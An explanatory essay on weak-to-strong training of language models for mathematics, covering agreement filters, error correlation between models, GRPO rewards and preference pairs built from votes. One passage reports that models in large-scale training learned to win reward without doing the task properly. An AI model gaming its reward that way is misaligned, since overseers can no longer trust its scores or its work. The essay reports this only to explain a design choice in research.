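# Training stronger models on the solutions, verdicts and trajectories of weaker ones

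## The question, the training methods and the measures of success

Large language models learn first from an enormous body of text and then from further training aimed at particular skills. Much of that further training uses text that other models wrote. In the usual arrangement, called distillation, a more capable model writes solutions or scores answers, and a less capable model learns from them. In weak-to-strong training, the more capable model (the *strong student*) learns from the less capable one (the *weak teacher*). The student is usually larger, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model (a "70B" model has 70 billion). The question is whether the student can learn to reason or act better than its teacher.

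The best available model has no stronger teacher, so distillation is not an option. *Gold answers*, the known correct final answers to training problems, may be missing too. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, sort the common ways of training language models by whether they need gold answers or a stronger model, and weak-to-strong learning is the only one on their list that needs neither. It also matters for safety, because people may soon be the weak teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that humans will have to supervise AI systems that surpass them on complex tasks. Small models are also cheap to run, which is a practical reason to use them as teachers.

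A student that copied its teacher perfectly would only match it, so any gain over the teacher needs explaining. The usual explanation is *elicitation*, meaning that the teacher's output only brings out an ability the student already has from its first training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) still treats the gains this way. Other theorists look at how errors pass from teacher to student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* studies linear regression with a student of exactly the teacher's capacity, which has no extra ability to elicit. The student can retain more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise, or the reverse, depending on how many examples the teacher labels.

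### From classification to reasoning

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI gave the question its current form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained small "teacher" models on correct labels, had them label fresh examples, and then trained much larger "student" models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to two-way classification, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. The researchers measured success by *performance gap recovered*, which is the student's lead over the teacher divided by the lead the same student would have after training on correct labels. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when an added training term strengthened the student's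 confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. On reply preferences, students recovered roughly 10% of the gap. The students also picked up their teachers' mistakes, in many cases agreeing with the teachers' labels noticeably more often than those labels were correct.

Two-way classification is an easy test of this kind of training. A student that rejects a wrong label necessarily chooses the right one, and blind guessing already scores 50% on balanced data. A mathematics problem has no fixed set of labels, so a student can reject its teacher's wrong answer and give a different wrong answer. The confidence term is also hard to apply to mathematics, as Yang and colleagues point out, because it was built for tasks with a fixed set of labels.

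A solution also has many steps. In one problem from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each. A mistake in the first step makes the later results wrong too. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a two-step problem correctly about 90% of the time and an eight-step problem about 66% of the time. But leaving the steps out is worse. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6B model to give the final answer directly, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

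So a teacher's solution can be wrong in ways that a label cannot. It may contain five good steps and one bad one, or it may be a *false positive solution*, which reaches the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a model that just adds the 4 and 2 in Beth's problem also gets 6.

### Solutions, verdicts and trajectories

A weak teacher can supply solutions for the student to learn from, or verdicts on whether the student's own answers are right. When the task is to operate a website or move through a game, it can also supply *trajectories*, the sequences of observations and actions from its attempts. A verdict carries far less information than a solution, but it lets the student find its own way to the answer. A trajectory is like a solution, except that the environment responds to every action, so an early mistake changes what the agent sees next.

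A model's *reasoning trace* is the series of steps it writes before its final answer. Recent reasoning models can write traces thousands of words long, with checks, dead ends and fresh starts.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest way to use solutions or trajectories. Training raises the probability that the student, given a problem, assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the example. The method treats good and bad examples alike, so if the teacher wrote 4 + 2 where it should have written 4 × 2, the student becomes more likely to make the same mistake unless someone filters out the example first.

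*Preference training* uses pairs of outputs for the same problem, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the student to favour the chosen one. Wrong solutions can serve as the rejected outputs. Two common methods are DPO, which measures the change in preference against a frozen copy of the starting model, and ORPO, which needs no such copy and adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning. Both need some way to decide which output in each pair should be the chosen one.

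Verdicts call for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward decides which of them become more likely. Whatever hands out the reward is the *verifier*: an answer key, a program that runs test cases, or another model. The reinforcement learning method in most of the experiments is *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization), which comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each problem the model samples a group of answers, and the verifier gives each a reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong in the simplest case. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

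advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

Suppose a model samples eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Now suppose the verifier mistakenly passes one of the six wrong answers. The mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. The three passed answers, including the wrong one, now get +1.29, and the other five get −0.77. Training now encourages a wrong answer that it would have discouraged, and it encourages the two right answers less than before. If all eight answers receive the same verdict, every reward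 equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Verdicts alone can improve a model substantially if the verifier is reliable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes GRPO training with 16 answers per question, rewards for correct final answers and for the required format, and no worked solutions to imitate. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the correct answers used for checking came from outside the model. A weak teacher that gives verdicts is a neural network, and DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use one as the judge on reasoning tasks because they had seen models in large-scale training learn to win reward without doing the task properly.

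Another method, *on-policy distillation*, combines imitation with the student's own attempts. The student writes the text, and the teacher's token probabilities guide the correction of each token. If the teacher has been trained with reinforcement learning, the student can instead learn only the teacher's *policy shift*, the change that this training made to the teacher's token probabilities. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that a student that learned this way from four smaller specialist models outperformed all four.

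### Four scores to beat

"The student surpassed its teacher" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a strong student often starts out ahead. Here is an invented case:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 30% |
| Strong student, untrained | 55% |
| Strong student, trained on the teacher's solutions | 45% |
| Strong student, trained on its own solutions | 58% |
| Strong student, trained on correct solutions | 70% |

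The trained student scores 15 points higher than its teacher but 10 points lower than the student did before training. Performance gap recovered does not reveal this loss because its formula leaves out the student's untrained score. The measure comes to (45 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30), or 37.5%, which looks like a respectable result.

The teacher's own score is the *weak floor*. Beating it shows that the student did not simply copy the teacher, while comparison with the student's score before training shows whether training helped. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports both a gain and a slight drop in a student that learned mathematics from a small expert model by plain on-policy distillation. The student's score rose from 38.9 to 54.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but slipped from 26.3 to 25.9 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The 0.4-point drop is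 too small to prove much, but a comparison with the teacher alone could not have detected it.

The untrained student's score depends on the prompt. A model that has never been trained on a task may fail when given only the question but do well when also given a few worked examples. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples became competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. Researchers who measure the untrained student with a poor prompt will therefore attribute to the teacher gains that a better prompt would have produced without training.

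Almost any fine-tuning on mathematics teaches a model to set out its steps and put the answer where the grader expects it. Training the student on its own solutions controls for this effect. If the student gains as much from its own solutions as from the teacher's, the teacher contributed nothing that the student could not have supplied itself. This comparison is demanding, and many papers leave it out. It is fair only if both sets of solutions are checked against gold answers or neither is, because checking gives the student outside help.

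The last row of the table is the *gold ceiling*, the student's score after training on correct data. Other kinds of training can exceed this score, because a set of correct solutions may be small, terse or unlike anything the student would write. Passing the gold ceiling therefore shows only that the weak data were more useful than that particular set of correct data. Reasoning gap recovered, a measure used in work with small reasoning models as teachers, is closely related to performance gap recovered and also depends on the choice of ceiling.

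Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *Pass@1* is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and *pass@k* is the share it solves at least once in *k* attempts. The two can move in opposite directions. When Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning a 6B model on the same data, its pass@1 kept improving while its pass@100 fell sharply, because its solutions had become too alike. A rise in pass@1 without a rise in pass@k suggests that the model has become more reliable at what it could already do, as one would expect from elicitation. *Coverage*, the matching measure for training data, is the share of training problems for which at least one sampled solution reaches the gold answer. Measuring it requires an answer key, even if the student never sees the key.

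### The benchmarks, and where AI mathematics stands now

Three collections of problems recur. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues published, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors.

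*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a much harder set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions, graded from level 1 to level 5. A program scores only the model's final answer, not its reasoning, by comparing the answer with the correct one after standardising the format. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

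AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong high school students, with 15 questions in three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy and lucky guesses rare. Contestants in recent years have averaged about six correct answers. Through 2026 there were two exams a year, so a full year's set has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Small differences in AIME scores therefore mean little unless researchers average over many attempts.

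The best AI systems have far surpassed all three. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems across mathematics (Palazzolo, *How OpenAI Beat Math*). In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expected that mathematicians who understood the papers' new ideas would do "all sorts of new things" with them. The same month, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help. A system built around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nine, and the model by itself solved seven. The only system built on a model with publicly downloadable weights solved none.

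Most weak-to-strong experiments use downloadable models, many of them small and several of them years old, because researchers need to train them and to know what went into their training. A 2023 model's score in the teens on MATH is therefore no guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The useful number is the difference between the same student's scores with and without the weak teacher's data. It is unclear how far that difference would carry over to a frontier model. A student that starts at 15% may have a good deal of unused ability to bring out, while one that already solves nearly everything on the test has almost no room to improve on it.

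## Llama2-70b fine-tuned on solutions from 2B and 7B models

Yang and colleagues extended weak-to-strong training from labels to written math solutions. They used the base version of Llama2-70b, a 2023 model from Meta, before instruction tuning. In separate runs, they fine-tuned it on solutions from three weaker models: Google's Gemma-2b, Meta's Llama2-7b, and Mistral-7b.

The researchers divided GSM8K's training set into halves and added similar problems from another project to bring each half to 7,000. They set aside 500 MATH problems for testing and divided the other 12,000 equally. Each teacher trained on the problems and gold solutions of one half, then wrote its own solutions to the questions of the other half. The student received only those questions and the teacher's solutions.

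So the student never saw a gold answer, but each teacher had learned from thousands of gold solutions how to solve such problems and set out an answer. The gold ceiling came from training the same student on gold solutions to the second half, which brought it to about 72% on GSM8K and 18% on MATH.

### Training on everything the teacher wrote

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on all of the teacher's solutions, right or wrong. On GSM8K this barely worked. Gemma-2b scored 25.17% and its student 29.04%, closing 8% of the gap between the teacher and the gold ceiling. Llama2-7b scored 33.81% and its student 42.38% (22% of the gap), while Mistral-7b scored 59.51% and its student 61.33% (15%). On MATH, Gemma-2b's student did worse than its teacher, scoring 10.0% against 11.6%. The difference is eight problems out of 500 and may be chance, but there is no sign of the gains that Burns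 and colleagues saw on language classification, where students typically recovered half the gap.

Much of the harm from training on the weak models' solutions came from the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues used the answer key to pick out the Gemma-2b solutions with correct final answers, which a true weak-to-strong setting would not allow. On MATH, 644 of the 6,000 solutions qualified, and a student trained on those alone scored 15.6%. Adding the 5,356 wrong ones lowered the score by 5.6 points. On GSM8K, training on the correct solutions alone gave 46.40%, 17 points more than training on the full set.

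Naive fine-tuning also worked poorly with newer Llama models. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained Llama 3 70B on all the solutions of Llama 3 8B Instruct and recovered 7% of the gap on GSM8K. That gap was less than six points wide because the small model already did well on the test. Naive fine-tuning does not always fail this badly. With DeepSeek's 7B and 67B models, it recovered 51% of a much wider gap.

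### Keeping the answers that two models share

Yang and colleagues had no answer key for checking the teacher's solutions, so they compared them with the student's own. They picked four of the teacher's solutions at random, correct or not, and put them in the student's prompt as worked examples. The student then answered every question in its half, and the researchers kept only the problems where its final answer matched the teacher's.

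Each surviving problem has two solutions, one from the teacher and one from the student. The researchers therefore trained three versions of Llama2-70b, one on the teacher's surviving solutions, one on the student's, and one on both.

On GSM8K, the researchers then repeated the process. The version trained on the teacher's solutions and the version trained on the student's own each answered all the questions again, without worked examples in the prompt. The researchers kept the problems on which both versions gave the same answer, and trained Llama2-70b afresh on the new solutions. They expected a second round to help only if the data were good enough, and on MATH they stopped after one round.

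The best student after two rounds scored 60.12% with Gemma-2b as the teacher, 63.76% with Llama2-7b and 68.39% with Mistral-7b. For Gemma-2b that is 31 points better than naive fine-tuning and about three quarters of the way to the gold ceiling. The GSM8K scores (in %) break down as follows:

| | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 25.17 | 33.81 | 59.51 |
| Student trained on all the teacher's solutions | 29.04 | 42.38 | 61.33 |
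| ... on the teacher's solutions that passed the filter | 42.91 | 53.68 | 65.96 |
| ... on the teacher's solutions with correct answers | 46.40 | 54.21 | 67.55 |
| ... on all its own solutions | 58.61 | 59.14 | 62.32 |
| ... on its own solutions that passed the filter | 59.21 | 61.71 | 65.43 |
| ... on its own solutions with correct answers | 63.86 | 64.29 | 66.64 |
| Best student after the second round | 60.12 | 63.76 | 68.39 |

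The filter cleans up the teacher's solutions very well. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, its result is within about half a point of the result from using the answer key.

The filter was less useful on MATH, where the two models rarely agreed. It kept only 448 of the 6,000 problems with Gemma-2b as the teacher, and 584 with Mistral-7b. The researchers thought this was too little to learn from, so they added randomly chosen rejected problems to bring the totals to 1,000 and 2,000. Gemma-2b's best student recovered 65% of the gap, which amounts to only about 20 test problems.

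### Why agreement is evidence

It may seem odd that a teacher that gets three problems in four wrong can vouch for anyone's answers. Suppose that the teacher is right with probability *p* and the student with probability *q*, independently of each other. Both are right on a share *pq* of the problems, and then their answers must match. Both are wrong on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and then their answers match only if they happen to be wrong in the same way. Call the chance of that *c*. The filter's precision, meaning the share of matching answers that are correct, is

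precision = *pq* ÷ [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c*]

If *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.56, which are close to the scores of Gemma-2b and of the student with four examples in its prompt, both models are right on 14% of problems and both are wrong on 33%. If *c*, the chance that two wrong answers match, is 0.05, wrong answers match on 1.65% of problems, and the precision is 0.14 ÷ 0.1565, or about 0.89. Keeping only the student's answers that match the weak teacher's therefore leaves a smaller set that is 89% correct, up from 56%. This works because a mathematics problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two wrong answers rarely match.

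If *c* is 0.3, wrong answers match on 9.9% of problems and the precision drops to 0.59. The filter then barely improves on the student's unfiltered answers, 56% of which were already correct. Setting the precision equal to *q* gives the break-even point, *c* = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), which is one third in this example. If the two models' wrong answers match more often than that, an answer they agree on is less likely to be right than the student's answers in general.

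In practice, the filter did about as well as in the more optimistic calculation. On GSM8K, the matching answers were correct 87.97% of the time for Gemma-2b, 89.82% for Llama2-7b and 92.38% for Mistral-7b. The Gemma-2b figure implies a *c* of about 0.06.

The formula assumes independence, which is not quite true, because both models find the same problems easy. They are therefore both right, and both wrong, more often than the formula predicts, which raises the precision slightly with numbers like these. The student's prompt also contained four of the teacher's solutions, and if the student picked up a faulty approach from them, *c* would be higher.

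When both models are poor, even a tiny *c* makes their agreement much less reliable. On MATH, only 46% of the answers shared by Llama2-7b and its student were correct. The reported shares of the gap imply that Llama2-7b scores about 4.4% on MATH, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on these models, gives 13.5% for Llama2-70b. With those values, a *c* of just 0.01 lowers precision to about 0.42. Agreement is therefore least reliable on problems that neither model can solve, where outside help would be most useful.

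A correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning either. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a stronger model, look for errors in samples of the GSM8K solutions that passed the filter. Of Gemma-2b's solutions, 87.97% had the right final answer, but GPT-4o found 73.1% to be free of mistakes. By GPT-4o's judgement, roughly one solution in seven reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

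### How often models make the same mistake

The filter's value depends on *c*, which researchers have measured directly for many pairs of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, the rate was 60% on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

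With numbers like these, the filter would be worse than no filter. When *c* is 0.6, the precision in the worked example is 0.41, so training the student on all its own answers would work better than training it only on those the teacher's filter keeps.

Models are less likely to agree on a wrong answer in open-ended mathematics, because more wrong answers are possible. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same problems to four models from different companies. All four agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of 500 MATH problems, none of 60 AIME problems, 3% of the hard science questions in GPQA, and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question. When all four gave the same answer to a MATH problem, it was correct 99.5% of the time. But four models are less likely than two to agree by chance, and these four were far better at mathematics than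 Gemma-2b.

Surprisingly, unanimous wrong answers were more common on GSM8K (1.4%) than on the harder MATH. Errors in GSM8K's answer key may be part of the reason. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of GSM8K problems have serious errors, and it is reasonable to suspect the key when four good models all disagree with it on a grade-school problem.

The choice of teacher matters too. Liu found that errors were most strongly correlated between repeated samples from one model (0.68), less so between models of the same family (0.52), and least between models of different families (0.47). Kim and colleagues also found more shared mistakes between models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. On this evidence, Llama2-7b should have been less useful for filtering than Gemma-2b, because it is a smaller model from the student's own family. If the student's own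 answers were about 56% correct in both cases, the implied *c* is 0.07 for Llama2-7b and 0.06 for Gemma-2b, a difference too small to be meaningful.

For Mistral-7b the same rough calculation gives 0.15. This fits another finding by Kim and colleagues, that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If the trend continues, each agreement will be less useful to filters of this kind as models improve, although better models also have fewer errors to share.

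Individual pairs of models can differ widely from the average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on GPQA-Diamond. Among the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. Someone using the filter would need an answer key to measure this share for their own pair, but the method is meant for cases where there is none.

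Another option is to check the teacher's answers against each other. Shi and colleagues had the teacher answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which its answers were consistent. This raised the Llama 3 student's GSM8K score from 75.20% to 80.28% and the DeepSeek student's from 62.39% to 71.11%. I expect consistency to be the weaker test, since a model that misunderstands a problem may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

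*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA-Diamond question in at least 80% of 50 attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Both kinds of filter also discard hard problems. As Shi and colleagues made their filter stricter, the average difficulty of the surviving MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale, and the share on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. Beyond a certain strictness, the student's score also fell, even though a larger share of the remaining answers was correct. To counter this, they had the newly trained student answer the discarded questions, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained the original model again on the enlarged set. This added 1.2 points for Llama 3 on GSM8K and 1.8 for DeepSeek.

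### What four examples in a prompt can do

The 31-point gain is measured against naive fine-tuning, which is a very weak baseline. To build the filter, Yang and colleagues had already prompted Llama2-70b with four of Gemma-2b's solutions, and with that prompt it scored 56.48% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Two rounds of filtering and fine-tuning raised this to 60.12%, a gain of 3.6 points. The version they used in the next stage, trained on both kinds of solution, scored 56.03%, slightly below the score from prompting alone.

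They chose that version because its pass@10 was 85.14%, five points higher than that of the version with the best single-attempt score. Its answers were more varied, which is useful for the preference training that followed. But the paper gives pass@10 only for trained students, so it is unclear whether training widened the range of problems that Llama2-70b could solve.

Without examples in the prompt, Llama2-70b scored 12.36% when given only the question and 18.35% when also told to think step by step, both lower than Gemma-2b's score. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the student was still largely unable to use the abilities it had. That is fair, but four examples from Gemma-2b were enough to bring out most of those abilities, and the resulting score is almost the same as the 56.8% that *Llama 2* reports for the model on GSM8K. The examples did not have to be good, since Gemma-2b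 gets most problems wrong and the researchers did not check the four solutions they drew. The student probably needed little more from Gemma-2b than a demonstration of the task and the format.

Better prompt examples helped more than the two rounds of filtering and fine-tuning. With four more carefully selected examples, the untrained student reached 64.06%, against 60.12% for the best student after those two rounds. Filtering and fine-tuning with the better examples added another 0.69 points. Yang and colleagues point out that choosing good examples without an answer key is difficult, so 64.06% is not a baseline one can count on reaching, but it does show how much of the apparent gain depends on the prompt.

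The table also includes a comparison with self-training, which many papers omit. A student trained on all of its own solutions scored 58.61%. Keeping only the solutions that agreed with Gemma-2b raised the score to 59.21%, a difference of eight problems out of 1,319. Training on Gemma-2b's own solutions, even when limited to those with correct answers, produced a student that scored 46.40%, ten points below the untrained student given four examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from solutions written in their own style.

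The other two teachers contributed more. Using agreement with Llama2-7b beat plain self-training by 2.6 points, and using agreement with Mistral-7b beat it by 3.1. Training on the Mistral-7b solutions that passed the filter also helped, giving 65.96%, against 62.32% for training on the student's own unfiltered solutions. But Mistral-7b was hardly weaker than the student on GSM8K, despite being smaller. It scored 59.51% after training on gold solutions, a little above what *Llama 2* reports for the student before fine-tuning.

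Goel and colleagues found signs in classification that a weaker teacher can teach a student something new. They also trained students on gold labels to estimate what elicitation alone could achieve. Students trained on the weak teacher's labels correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that only the gold-trained student had got right, which points to elicitation. They also correctly answered 42.2% of those that only the teacher had got right, which elicitation does not explain, though some of these answers may have been lucky because the tasks had only two possible answers. Gains were larger where teacher and student made different mistakes, but the correlation between similarity and gain weakened from −0.85 to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

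For Gemma-2b and Llama2-70b, elicitation accounts for nearly all of the gain, and prompting is enough to get most of it. Yang and colleagues found the same with a newer student, Llama3-70b. In early tests on GSM8K and MATH, worked examples in the prompt elicited most of what the model could do, and fine-tuning added little or made performance worse, which they attributed to unstable training. They moved that student to a harder set of problems instead.

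## The strong model selects its own training pairs

The agreement filter discards the problems on which teacher and student disagree, including most of the teacher's mistakes. Yang and colleagues use those mistakes in a second stage of training. The fine-tuned student decides by vote which answers are right, and the teacher's solutions serve as examples to follow or avoid.

### Building a pair from ten votes

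The second stage starts from the version of Llama2-70b that was trained on the teacher's and its own filtered solutions. This student writes ten solutions to every question in its half of the training set, including the questions that the filter rejected. The student's confidence is the share of the ten solutions that reach the most common final answer. The researchers drop questions where this share is below 0.6. For the rest, they treat the most common answer as correct, without looking at the answer key.

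They then compare the student's majority answer with the teacher's answer. If the two match, they build a preference pair with the teacher's solution as chosen and one of the student's minority solutions as rejected. If the two differ, they choose one of the student's majority solutions and reject the teacher's solution.

In one problem from the paper, John has five more than twice as many roommates as Bob, who has 10. The weak teacher overlooked "twice" and added 10 and 5 to get 15. The student's solutions reached 25, one by direct arithmetic and another with an expression in *x*. The training pair therefore has a solution ending in 25 as the preferred response and the teacher's solution ending in 15 as the rejected one, and preference training moves the student away from solutions that skip the doubling.

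Under this rule, the student's vote always decides which solution is rejected. If seven of the student's ten solutions had reached 15 and the teacher had correctly found 25, the teacher's solution would have become the rejected one.

The rule also produces a pair only when some answers differ. If all ten of the student's solutions and the teacher's give the same answer, there is nothing to reject. With Llama2-7b as the teacher, the version of the student trained only on its own solutions wrote nearly the same solution ten times on more than 36% of the questions. The version trained on both kinds of solution wrote more varied solutions, which helped in forming pairs.

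### Gains on GSM8K and a split on MATH

The researchers tried both DPO and ORPO. The scores (in %) were:

| | Gemma-2b | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before preference training | 56.03 | 62.62 | 68.39 |
| GSM8K, after DPO | 64.52 | 66.19 | 70.96 |
| GSM8K, after ORPO | 63.91 | 68.16 | 72.18 |
| MATH, before preference training | 14.20 | 14.00 | 14.80 |
| MATH, after DPO | 11.60 | 12.00 | 13.40 |
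| MATH, after ORPO | 16.00 | 15.00 | 17.00 |

On GSM8K every student improved. Gemma-2b's student gained the most, 8.49 points with DPO, and finished eight points above what prompting with four of Gemma-2b's solutions had achieved. This is better evidence that training helps than the first stage gave, although prompting with better-chosen examples had come within half a point of its final score. Mistral-7b's student scored highest, at 72.18%, level with the gold ceiling.

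Some of the 8.49-point gain may be recovery from harm done by earlier training. The version that entered this stage had trained on Gemma-2b's solutions as well as the student's own, and it started about four points behind the version trained only on the student's own. Gemma-2b gets most problems wrong, so its solutions probably ended up mostly as the rejected halves of the preference pairs, and training on those pairs may have undone some of the earlier imitation. The gain is 4.4 points when measured from the better version.

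On MATH the two methods pulled in opposite directions. DPO cost the students between 1.4 and 2.6 points, and ORPO gained them between 1.0 and 2.2, which is five to eleven problems out of 500. (Another table in the paper swaps the starting scores of the Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b students, so those two MATH columns are uncertain.)

The votes were less reliable here because the models that produced them had been trained on poor data. After the researchers added rejected problems to the filtered MATH data, only about 25% to 32% of the first-stage solutions for Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b had the right final answer. DPO may also handle such data worse than ORPO. It rewards only a wider gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected solutions, so it can make both less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. ORPO includes ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen solution, which works against this.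 Yang and colleagues cite earlier studies that attributed drops in MATH performance to DPO's lack of a constraint on the chosen solution's likelihood.

The ORPO-trained students scored above the gold ceiling on the hardest MATH problems, levels 4 and 5, which make up 262 of the 500 test problems. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that learning from incorrect solutions works. Over the whole test, however, the students scored 15% to 17% against a ceiling of about 18%, so they must have scored below the ceiling on the easier problems. No student solved more than 85 problems in total, so the claim about the hardest levels is based on few solved problems.

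### Pairs made without the teacher

To test whether the teacher's solutions mattered, Yang and colleagues also built pairs in which the student wrote both solutions. They ran this control once, on GSM8K with DPO and Llama2-7b as the teacher. The student's score fell from 62.62% to 62.40%, which is three fewer correct answers out of 1,319. Training on pairs that included the teacher's solutions had given the student 47 more correct answers.

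Their explanation is that, without an answer key, the chosen solution is just one that ends in the student's most frequent answer, so training on the pair reinforces a preference the student already has. The teacher makes mistakes that the student doesn't usually make. If all ten of the student's solutions to the roommates problem include the doubling, comparing them won't show that this step matters. The teacher's wrong solution is informative because it leaves the step out.

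The teacher's mistakes may also have helped partly by making more pairs possible, which the control does not rule out. When all ten of the student's answers agree, the student cannot supply a rejected solution, but a teacher that gets the problem wrong can.

A model can also learn a lot from pairs made entirely of its own solutions. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained the base version of Llama-3 8B without a teacher. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. A solution with the most common answer became the chosen one, and a solution with the least common answer became the rejected one. Training used DPO with an added fine-tuning term and gave more weight to pairs with a wider margin of votes. After two rounds, the model's score rose from 41.17% to 63.91% on GSM8K and from 14.46% to 19.72% on MATH. Using gold answers to pick the pairs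 gave only slightly higher scores, 64.29% and 20.32%. The unsupervised version still used gold answers for about 800 held-out problems from each dataset to choose settings and decide which checkpoint to keep.

The starting score of 41.17% comes from a base model with no examples in its prompt, so some of the gain probably just reflects familiarity with the task. But fine-tuning the model on its majority answers, without any rejected solutions, reached only 56.71% on GSM8K. Training on the preference pairs gave a score about seven points higher.

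The models' different starting points may help explain why the two findings differ. Prasad and colleagues' model gained 20 points on GSM8K in the first round and 3 in the second. Yang and colleagues' student had already been through two rounds of training on filtered answers before the control began, so training on its own votes may have had little left to add. If so, the control shows only that a weak teacher's mistakes can still help after self-made pairs have stopped helping. The control also used plain DPO, and this difference in loss functions may have contributed.

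### Ten questions on OlympicArena

Yang and colleagues used OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad-level problems in several subjects, for a test closer to the situation that weak-to-strong training is meant for. They used Llama3-8b-instruct as the teacher for the base version of Llama3-70b, with 6,020 questions without answers. They had first fine-tuned their other teachers on gold solutions, but they did not do this with Llama3-8b-instruct, which had already received general instruction training from Meta.

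The teacher scored 11.82% on the 313 test questions. The untrained student scored 8.63% with four of the teacher's solutions in its prompt, so the strong model was stronger only in size and potential. Naive fine-tuning on all the teacher's solutions gave 12.46%. The best first-stage version of the student reached 13.10%, but the version that entered the second stage scored 11.82%, the same as the teacher. Preference training then raised that version's score to 15.65%.

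The final student answered 49 questions correctly, against 39 after naive fine-tuning and 37 for the teacher. The difference between the two students is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 if their results are treated as independent. One run with one pair of models cannot establish a gain of that size. The procedure did run without a teacher specially trained on gold solutions, though, and the result was in the same direction as those on GSM8K. There was no control using self-made pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the teacher's mistakes.

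### Why repeated voting runs out

A student improved by one round of voting and training could vote again, but this cannot go on for long. Suppose, as an idealised example, that a student gives the right answer 70% of the time on three quarters of the problems. On the remaining quarter, it is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 70%. Its average score is 60%. Both kinds of problem pass a confidence threshold of 0.6, because confidence here measures only how often an answer recurs.

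If training succeeds completely, the student always gives its majority answer, and its score rises to 75%. But it now gets the last quarter of the problems wrong every time, whereas before training it would have solved about 97% of them at least once in ten attempts. Every vote is now unanimous, even for the wrong answers, so another round of voting changes nothing and a stricter threshold would no longer remove those answers.

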